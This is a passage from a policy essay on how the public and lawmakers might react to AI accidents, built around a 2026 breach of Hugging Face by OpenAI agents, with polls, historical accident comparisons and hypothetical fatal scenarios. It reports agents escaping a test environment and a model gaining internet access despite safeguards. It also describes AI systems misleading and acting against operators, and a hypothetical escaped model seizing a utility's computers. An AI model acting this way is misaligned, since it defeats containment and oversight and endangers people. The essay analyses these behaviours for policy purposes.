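| July 23 | AI Kill Switch Act | Needs a new law |
| Late July | House bill on security audits | Needs a new law |
| August | Alabama subpoena | State law on deceptive trade |
| September | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Needs a new law |
| September 10 | Hawley's inquiry | Congress's power to investigate |
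| September 29 | Lawsuit over the breach | State computer-access law |
| Confirmed in October | Federal Trade Commission subpoenas | Federal consumer protection law |

A company's stated purpose also matters under consumer protection law. Regulators can act against companies that mislead the public, so a developer that has promised safety may have to show that its conduct matched the promise. A developer that had promised only speed or low prices would be less exposed to that charge.

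### Cyber defense, science and China

OpenAI mainly appealed to cyber defense after the breach. In its July 21 statement, it argued that security teams need powerful models to find weaknesses before attackers do, and it gave Hugging Face special access to its models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, accepted that purpose and asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing to build defenses, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported that OpenAI helped rally the industry behind an open letter about AI-powered cyberattacks in late August.

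The breach both weakened and strengthened this argument. OpenAI ran the test to learn which safeguards its models needed, so a safety exercise caused the harm. People in the smoke-alarm experiments punished harm caused by safety measures especially severely.

Most accidents make people doubt that a program can achieve its aim, but this breach showed that the models were very good at hacking. The worse the breach looked, the stronger the case that defenders needed the same tools. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins suspected that OpenAI saw this advantage, and called its statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*.

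Scientific benefit was much less prominent. OpenAI did not mention medicine or scientific discovery in its July 21 statement, perhaps because they had little to do with the stolen dataset. Moran said simply that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should".

Competition with China was the main argument against slowing down. At the September hearing, Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, also worried that slowing down would put the United States at a disadvantage. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let AI agents run out of control.

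Supporters of regulation also cited the race in their arguments. Mark Beall, president of The AI Policy Network, which supports the Kill Switch Act, argued that better control would let American AI accelerate, since "brakes are the reason cars go fast". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for tools to coordinate the pace of development between companies and between countries. By his reasoning, having a rival is a reason to negotiate, a view American officials rarely took of the Soviet Union during the race to the Moon.

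Politicians seem more persuaded by the race argument than voters are. Balara reported that only two in ten voters in the December 2025 Fox News poll chose rapid advancement "to stay ahead of countries like China" over careful development. The question made them choose between the two, but many may want both.

### Opinion before the breach

Americans' opinion of AI had worsened before July 2026. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, to 55%. In May, Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported an Economist/YouGov poll in which 71% said AI was developing too fast.

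The Gallup survey that found less favorable attitudes toward AI in 2026 probably also preceded the breach, because Semafor reported the results on July 29, eight days after OpenAI's disclosure. Nearly four in ten adults said AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, and 27% trusted businesses to use it responsibly. Gallup said the change was largest among young adults.

Concern about jobs explains much of this decline better than accidents do. In the polls behind the 11-point rise, the share of people who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs grew from 56% to 70% (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Local concerns also mattered. In March, 65% opposed an AI data center in their community, most often citing electricity costs and water use (Texas Scorecard, 2026).

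Most people also believed in the companies' scientific purpose, though they doubted it was the only one. CBS News (2026) polled 2,064 adults on May 13–15 about what AI companies were trying to do. Of these, 78% thought the companies were seeking power and 71% thought they were trying to advance science and medicine, so at least 49% believed both.

### Opinion after the breach

Quinnipiac's question about harm is the best available test of the breach's effect, because the pollster asked it both before and after. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good, two points fewer than in March. If the September sample was about as large as March's 1,397 respondents, chance could easily produce a difference of up to about four points. The breach may therefore have had a small effect in either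 direction, but clearly not one as large as the change over the previous year.

The harm question may be a poor measure of worry about rogue agents, since few people expect one to break into their own computer. In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous agents.

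About 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 3% had a lot. This distrust would make it harder for the companies to cite a good purpose after an accident, even a purpose that most people believe they are pursuing.

| Poll | Timing in 2026 | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | March, before the breach | More harm or more good in daily life? | 55% more harm |
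| Economist/YouGov | May, before the breach | Pace of AI development | 71% too fast |
| Quinnipiac | September, after the breach | More harm or more good in daily life? | 53% more harm |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28, after the breach | Pace of AI development in the US | 64% too quickly |

Different pollsters asked different questions about pace, so the two results don't show that people became more relaxed. The September figure comes from a survey of 2,140 adults reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). About eight in ten wanted the government to make protecting workers and keeping AI under human control high priorities. The parties largely agreed on both, but disagreed more about competition with other countries.

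Other evidence suggests that concern did grow. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) described a poll from September 18–21 in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. By then the public had also heard the researchers' warnings and the proposal to ban superintelligence. According to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), the share of respondents angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. That period includes the breach, but also almost two years of other news.

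People mostly wanted conditions on AI development, as they had on nuclear power after Three Mile Island. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. Given four choices about pace, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

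Voters have so far had more power over data centers than over the models inside them. A town can refuse a data center, much as Suffolk County refused to help open the Shoreham reactor, but it has no vote on a training run. On November 3, voters sided against data centers in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents talked about utility bills, water and pollution, so these results are weak evidence of how voters felt about the breach.

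Researchers could still test the breach's effect more precisely. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents a national survey that ended on July 19, two days before OpenAI took responsibility. If the center repeats its questions, it can compare the answers with a baseline only months old that already reflects most of the public's worries about jobs and data centers.

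## What a fatal accident from advanced AI would probably set off

The AI agent incidents of 2026 killed nobody, so they only show how people respond to an alarming near miss. Older accidents are a better guide to how people respond to deaths. The table scores the main historical cases on the five factors. A plus means the factor helped the program survive, a minus means it hurt, and ± means its effect was mixed. In the alternatives column, a plus means people had no good substitute for the program.

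| Case | Purpose | Consent to the risk | Trust | Investigation | Alternatives | Outcome, from 1 (no change) to 5 (halt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R101, 1930 | + | ± | ± | ± | − | 5 |
| *Hindenburg*, 1937 | ± | ± | − | ± | − | 5 |
| Comet, 1954 | + | ± | ± | + | ± | 3, but 5 for the Comet 1 |
| Polio vaccine, 1955 | + | − | + | + | + | 3 |
| USS *Thresher*, 1963 | + | + | + | ± | + | 3 |
| Apollo 1, 1967 | + | + | ± | + | + | 3 |
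| Swine flu vaccine, 1976 | ± | + | − | ± | − | 5 |
| Three Mile Island, running plants | ± | − | − | + | ± | 3 |
| Three Mile Island, new plants | ± | − | − | + | − | 5, mostly under way before |
| *Challenger*, 1986 | ± | + | ± | + | ± | 4 |
| Gelsinger's trial, 1999 | + | ± | − | ± | − | 5 |
| *Columbia*, 2003 | ± | + | ± | + | ± | 3, later 5 |
| Fukushima, Japan's plants | ± | − | − | + | ± | 3, after a long pause |
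| Uber, 2018 | + | − | ± | + | − | 3, later sold |
| 737 MAX, 2018–19 | − | ± | − | + | + | 3 |
| Cruise, 2023 | + | − | − | ± | − | 5 |
| Elevidys, 2025 | + | ± | − | − | + | 4 |

### Which factors track the outcomes

Eleven of these programs continued or resumed, counting the Shuttle after *Columbia* and Uber's tests, which ended later. Six stopped for good.

| Factor | Plus, among the 11 that continued | Plus, among the 6 that ended | Minus, among the 11 that continued | Minus, among the 6 that ended |
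|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Consent | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Trust | 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Investigation | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternatives | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

Whether a program survived was most closely related to whether people had an alternative. In all six programs that ended, people had a substitute or no longer needed the program. Good investigations were the next most closely related to survival. Nine of the eleven surviving programs had one, compared with one of the six that ended. Purpose was barely related to survival, and consent only slightly more so. About half of the programs in each group had an inspiring or widely valued purpose.

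Five of the six programs that ended faced distrust, but so did four of the survivors: the 737 MAX, Elevidys, and the existing reactors in the United States and Japan. None of those four was easy to replace. Distrust therefore seems to end programs mainly when people can manage without them. Three Mile Island shows this within a single accident, because running and planned reactors shared the same purpose, distrust and inquiry, but utilities had much less use for the planned ones.

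These patterns are weaker than the counts make them look. The scores are judgments made after the outcomes were known, and hindsight tends to make patterns neater. A government or company may also investigate harder when it wants to keep a program, so a good inquiry can be a sign that the program will survive as well as a reason it does. Purpose may also work indirectly, by determining what counts as a substitute. If Apollo's aim had been to study the Moon rather than to beat the Russians there, robots could have done much of the work.

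### Windows for new policy

The response to an accident also depends on the politics of the moment. The political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on American health and transportation policy, described three largely independent streams: officials notice problems, experts develop solutions, and the political mood changes. A major change becomes possible when advocates can attach an existing solution to a recognized problem while the mood favors it. Kingdon called this a window of opportunity. A disaster, or "focusing event", can open the window, but it closes quickly.

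In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) defines a focusing event as a sudden, rare and harmful event that the public and policymakers learn about at the same time. He now doubts his earlier suggestion that such events clarify a problem by making people study its causes. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act long before the official inquiry began, and conservatives had wanted much of the act for years. School shootings prompted theories about guns, video games, parenting and school budgets, but Congress mostly passed harsher penalties and money for school security, which were easy to legislate. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry told Congress that the accident was a success because the backup systems had worked.

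A fatal AI accident would probably help the bills that already exist, whether or not they would have prevented it. There are already proposals for a kill switch, independent audits and incident reports. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar called for mandatory testing, disclosure of incidents and international cooperation soon after OpenAI's admission. If a medical AI gave patients the wrong doses, a limit on doses might do more good than a kill switch, but the kill switch already has a bill with sponsors in both parties.

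The mood has also become more favorable to regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by September 2026 even Senator Ted Cruz, a prominent advocate of beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that guardrails were necessary. Congress still passed none of the main bills that autumn. It is too early to say that the Hugging Face breach failed as a focusing event, since Birkland usually looks for effects over two years. Kingdon also observed that a disaster that can look like a fluke on its own looks like part of a trend when another soon follows. A fatal accident in 2027 would follow the incidents of 2026, so it could look like part of a trend.

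### Would a warning shot work?

Many people who worry about advanced AI expect governments to act only after a warning shot. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told an Indian conference that only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would make world leaders act, according to NDTV's *Chernobyl-scale disaster warning in AI pioneer Stuart Russell's note to world*. Others think a disaster might not be enough.

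Severity alone doesn't seem to decide which incidents people notice. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records, including those of domestic violence victims. The August 2026 essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?* points out that this got far less attention than the Hugging Face breach, which did much less damage. It suggests that the breach stood out partly because the AI companies themselves said it mattered, but the lack of a human culprit may be a better explanation. Nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so there was no criminal to blame instead of the technology. By contrast, when Anthropic itself announced in November 2025 that Chinese state hackers were using Claude to do 80–90% of the work in a series of attacks, the news made the front pages, but the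 sense of urgency was gone within a month.

Some researchers who want to stop the development of superintelligence have tried to list what a warning shot would need. It would have to come early enough and be vivid, sudden and surprising. People would also have to attribute it to AI and turn against AI development because of it. These last two conditions are the hardest to meet. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus, investigators might never prove it, just as scientists still argue about where COVID-19 came from. Even with proof, many people would want more AI to help develop vaccines. Cyberattacks are easier to trace, but they also make people want better AI defenses. A piece in Lawfare similarly criticized OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach, saying the apology "doubles as an advertisement".

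Campaigners for a pause in AI development also argue that an accident persuades only people who already have some idea of what it would mean. For instance, the release of ChatGPT in 2022 alarmed people who had expected fluent conversation to be one of the last abilities machines would acquire, while others saw it as an amusing new product. The campaigners conclude that waiting for a disaster is useless as well as callous, because the work of persuading people has to come first.

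A more optimistic view is that governments could regulate advanced AI without a disaster happening first. Politicians could often wait for deaths before regulating a technology because they weren't at risk themselves. Advanced AI might threaten them too, and governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had used one. Concern about AI has also grown quickly without a catastrophe, and job losses could increase it further. The 2026 polls support part of this argument, since most of the measured decline in opinion came before the Hugging Face breach, but they don't show that concern is enough to pass a law. Skeptics reply that people change their minds for emotional reasons and rarely because of a forecast, though a vivid story about the future might have some of the same effect as a real event.

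There may also be no single event to react to. Researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, expect people to lose control of AI gradually, as systems withhold information, then mislead their operators, then act against them. IST's *Q&A* (2026) describes a five-level severity scale meant to show policymakers when to step in. The important boundary is between levels three and four, where the damage may become irreversible. A scale like this could help officials act before a disaster if they agree in advance on what they will do at each level. Otherwise, each small step is easy to treat as normal, as NASA did with eroded seals and falling foam.

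### The fear of a "Chernobyl moment"

Some people worry about the opposite reaction, in which a public frightened by one accident gives up a useful technology. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), from the Washington think tank the Center for a New American Security, argues that a large disaster could lead to burdensome rules, delay new medicines and let China take the lead. The Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge prefers a comparison with the *Hindenburg* disaster, which he said ended interest in airships everywhere. Futurism quoted him as saying that "a similar moment is a real risk for AI".

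Comparisons to Three Mile Island and airship accidents overstate how much those accidents caused each technology's decline. CNAS cites an analysis that associates Three Mile Island with a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide, but American reactor orders had collapsed before the accident. Airships were replaced by airplanes, whereas AI has no obvious safer replacement, so the historical pattern suggests that a single accident is unlikely to end its use. An accident could more realistically end particular uses, since a hospital can go back to its old software and a town can refuse robotaxis.

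CNAS recommends government testing of advanced models, a central system for reporting incidents, and a plan for responding to them. It doesn't use the danger of a backlash as an argument against regulation. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) said that the Hugging Face breach would not be the last incident of its kind. So people who fear that an accident will stop AI want some of the same things from the government as people who fear that it won't.

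### Is Apollo 1 a good guide?

Most of the technologies and programs that survived fatal accidents had a fault that someone could find and fix. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website for a book that argues against building superintelligence, says this is why Apollo 1 is a poor guide to AI. NASA's engineers understood every part of their spacecraft, so they could trace the fire to its source and change the design. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer can't trace the behavior to a faulty part, because the model's abilities come from training and nobody designed them one by one. Instead, the developer retrains the model until the behavior becomes rare. On this view, AI companies are like alchemists who see their colleagues go mad but don't know that mercury is the cause.

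The comparison is a bit unfair to the AI companies, because it overstates what NASA knew. The main text says the engineers worked out "exactly" what went wrong, but a footnote says only that they found the probable cause. NASA could still make the cabin safer without knowing for certain what started the fire.

AI developers have remedies of the same kind. They can cut a test model off from the internet, give an agent fewer permissions or require a person to approve certain actions, all without understanding why the model misbehaves. But unlike a fire, an AI model can find ways around the barriers meant to contain it. OpenAI's agents found a way out of an isolated test environment, and another OpenAI model gained limited internet access after the company had tightened its safeguards. The argument against the Apollo comparison is therefore strongest for very capable models, which are most likely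 to defeat a barrier not designed for their particular behavior.

People who expect to learn from incidents reply that laboratory safety research has limits. An accident provides a detailed, real failure that engineers can reproduce and study. Aviation became safe this way, and so, more or less, did every earlier technology. For AI, this would mean fixing small failures as they occur instead of stopping until someone proves the technology is safe.

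The disagreement is about whether people can learn about large failures from small ones. If a more capable model fails in the same ways as a weaker one, only more often or more seriously, then each incident makes the next model safer. If it fails in new ways, the lessons may not apply. *If Anyone Builds It* takes the second view and adds that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots", so any disaster people survived would have to come from a weaker system. People could then draw the wrong conclusion, for example that the system failed because it wasn't intelligent enough. The website says politicians might still use such a disaster to ban superintelligence, much as some American officials who already wanted to invade Iraq used the September 11 attacks to justify it. As in Kingdon's account, people in government would need to have the policy ready.

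### Four hypothetical accidents

The predictions below assume an accident in the next few years, in the United States or caused by it, that kills between a few people and a few dozen. History is a poor guide to an AI accident that kills many thousands. The percentages are rough judgments, not calculations.

| Accident | Most likely outcome within two years | Confidence | What would prove it wrong |
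|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent's error kills hospital patients | 4: the agent loses the task that killed them, and the model behind it stays in use | 70% | The agent does the same task again without new limits, or its developer withdraws the model everywhere |
| An AI-designed drug kills volunteers in a trial | The trial ends (5), but AI drug design goes on much as before (1) | 80% | Regulators suspend other companies' trials because AI designed the drugs |
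| A military AI system kills civilians | 3: the system returns under tighter rules | 70% | Congress bans such systems, the armed forces retire this one, or they change nothing |
| A test model escapes and kills bystanders | 3: the developer's frontier training resumes under new legal rules | 55% | Training is still stopped after two years, or resumes under the company's own rules alone |

Suppose an AI agent that adjusts drug doses misreads a supplier's new labels, and 14 patients in several hospitals die over a month. At first nobody would blame AI. One hospital might suspect a faulty pump, another a software update, and lawyers would have reasons to prefer some explanations over others. By the time someone compared the records, the deaths might no longer be news. This delay would weaken the public reaction, but if the developer had noticed the pattern earlier, the delay would also make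 the developer look evasive.

History suggests that the agent's good purpose would not protect it. The patients probably never chose the software, and hospitals could return to having staff set the doses. But the fault would be unusually easy to guard against, for example with a maximum dose and a pharmacist's approval. Together, these factors point to a restriction like the one on Elevidys. The underlying model would probably stay in use because it would also be doing many unrelated jobs. Lawmakers restricted chatbots by age and feature for the same reason. A quick return under tighter rules would be more likely if patients had come to depend on the agent, perhaps because hospitals had cut the staff who used to do its work.

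If three volunteers died of liver failure in a trial of an AI-designed drug, the AI's role would hardly matter. People know that experimental drugs can be dangerous, the volunteers would have signed consent forms, and a regulator would already be in charge. Investigators would study the drug in much the same way as one designed by a chemist. The company would probably abandon the drug, and most people would see an ordinary failed trial.

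Concealment could change this. If the company's own model had predicted liver damage and the consent form didn't mention it, the case would resemble Jesse Gelsinger's, and regulators would have reason to examine the company's other trials. They would have reason to look at other companies only if several AI-designed drugs failed in the same way. The FDA looked more widely at gene therapy after the French leukemia cases for this reason.

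Suppose that during a war, a system that selects targets mistakes a shelter for a command post, and a strike kills 40 civilians abroad. The victims would have had no vote in the country that killed them. The armed forces would investigate themselves and keep some of the evidence secret. A human officer would probably have approved the strike, so much of the blame might fall on that officer instead of the software.

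The military would also find the technology hard to give up. An estimated 80,000 people in the US armed forces use the Maven Smart System, which applies AI to sensor data and has greatly sped up the selection of targets. Commanders who believe a rival has a similar system are likely to see an accident as a reason to improve their own. The losses of the submarines *Thresher* and *Kursk* suggest that a military program can survive a disaster because commanders have the authority to continue it. Its survival would be much less certain if the dead were American civilians, since their families could sue, testify and vote. An AI company could also refuse to let the military keep using its models this way, as Anthropic refused to allow the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons.

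**Bystanders and an escaped model.** If a model under test escaped, took over a utility's computers to get more computing power, and cut electricity to a city during a heat wave, killing thirty people, almost everything would count against the developer. The victims would never have used its product, few Americans trust the leaders of AI companies, and the developer would hold most of the evidence. If the test was meant to improve safety, people might be even angrier, as with the faulty smoke alarm. The public would also lose nothing obvious if training stopped, because nobody outside the company would be using the model yet.

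The incidents of 2026 would make the new accident hard to dismiss as an isolated failure, as the first 737 MAX crash did for the second. OpenAI has already called the Hugging Face breach a warning shot, so developers would struggle to claim that deaths from a later escape were unforeseeable. This kind of accident is the most likely to meet the two difficult conditions for a warning shot, because people would blame AI and have no obvious reason to want more AI.

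A pause of several months at the developer seems very likely. A permanent halt seems less likely, because governments and investors want the next model's capabilities and rivals would still be training their own models. There is perhaps a 15% chance that the United States would stop all frontier training for a year or more. That chance would rise if investigators couldn't explain how the model escaped, or if a second company's model escaped during the investigation.

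### Competition between companies

No historical case had several well-funded companies racing to build the same general-purpose technology while their governments competed too. NASA could stop flying to the Moon without another American agency taking its place. If one AI company stops, the others can carry on, and may hire its staff and win its customers.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a mathematical model of such a race to argue that a warning shot alone would change little. A simplified version with invented numbers illustrates the reasoning. Two companies compete for a prize worth 100, and the loser gets nothing. The new technology may cause a disaster that hurts both companies equally, whichever one wins.

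| Cost of a disaster to each company | Chance if this company wins | Chance if its rival wins | This company's expected result if it wins | If it loses | Advantage of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 10% | 50 | −50 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| 500 | 5% | 10% | 75 | −50 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 10% | 50 | −100 | 150 |

In the top two rows, the company believes after a warning shot that a disaster would be twice as bad as it had thought. Winning and losing both get worse by the same amount, so winning is still better by 100. In the bottom two rows, the company believes it is more careful than its rival. The same warning then gives it more reason to race, because keeping the rival from winning now matters more. Safety-focused developers already make a similar argument for staying at the frontier, and every company can believe that it is more careful than its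 rivals.

In the second row of the table, the winner expects to gain nothing and the loser expects to lose 100, so neither company would be worse off if both stopped and got zero. But neither can reach that outcome by stopping alone. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a warning shot changes the result only if it is bad enough to lead to outside measures, such as making companies liable for the damage or having the winner share its profits.

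The model assumes the winner takes nearly everything, which is a strong assumption when several AI companies already have paying customers. The model also leaves out other reasons a company may have to stop, such as lawsuits, worried staff or its own rules. OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 without waiting for its rivals. But that pause lasted two weeks, so it is weak evidence of whether a company would accept a delay long enough to lose its lead.

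An accident can also give rivals a reason to cooperate. In December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and compare their performance, because they understood that an accident at one plant would hurt them all. AI companies are in a similar position if the public doesn't distinguish between them. But they compete for customers much more directly than the utilities did, and may prefer to advertise that the accident involved a competitor's system.

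### One technology with many uses

Having many uses mostly protects AI. In the historical cases, the quality of the alternatives was the best guide to the outcome, and AI has good alternatives in some uses and poor ones in others. An accident is therefore likely to end or restrict the use that caused it while the same model continues elsewhere. Regulators ground a whole fleet of jetliners over a dangerous fault because it threatens passengers on every route, but a model that makes fatal errors with drug doses may seem perfectly safe to someone who uses it to write software.

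A fatal accident in medical use could come from how the model pursues its goals rather than from what it knows about medicine. If so, the same fault could appear in any of its jobs, and restricting the medical use would seem sensible but leave most of the danger in place. An investigation that could distinguish these two kinds of fault would be more useful than one that only established who was to blame.

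### Rivalry between states

Chernobyl is the best example of an accident that led to international agreements. Within five months, governments had drafted one convention requiring countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbors and another on helping each other in an emergency. Three Mile Island led to no such agreements, and Fukushima led only to a voluntary action plan.

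Several conditions made the Chernobyl agreements easier to reach. The fallout crossed borders, and nobody could seriously dispute where it came from. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had the Soviet Union as a member and staff who could draft a treaty. Warning one's neighbors was an obvious remedy, and the new Soviet leadership wanted to appear more open. The 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer had similar advantages, including substitutes for the chemicals that damaged it. COVID-19 did far more harm than Chernobyl or ozone depletion, but governments disagreed about its origin and put their own citizens first. They took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, which the United States has not joined.

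An AI accident would start with fewer of these advantages. No international body has comparable authority over AI, and a government could dispute whether the fault lay with the model, the company using it or a foreign hacker. The United States and China also treat AI as a source of power over each other. If the accident happened in China, Americans might dismiss it as a Chinese failure, as many West Europeans could dismiss Chernobyl as a Soviet one. If it happened in the United States, Chinese developers would gain time.

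The American and Chinese AI industries are less separate than talk of a race suggests. During the Hugging Face breach, American models attacked an American company and a Chinese open model helped with the defense, according to Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*. Borders also wouldn't stop an escaped model. After a fatal accident that affected more than one country, a modest agreement to warn other countries about dangerous incidents, like the first convention adopted after Chernobyl, therefore seems achievable. An agreement to stop training would be much harder to reach, because each government would have to trust the other to stop too.
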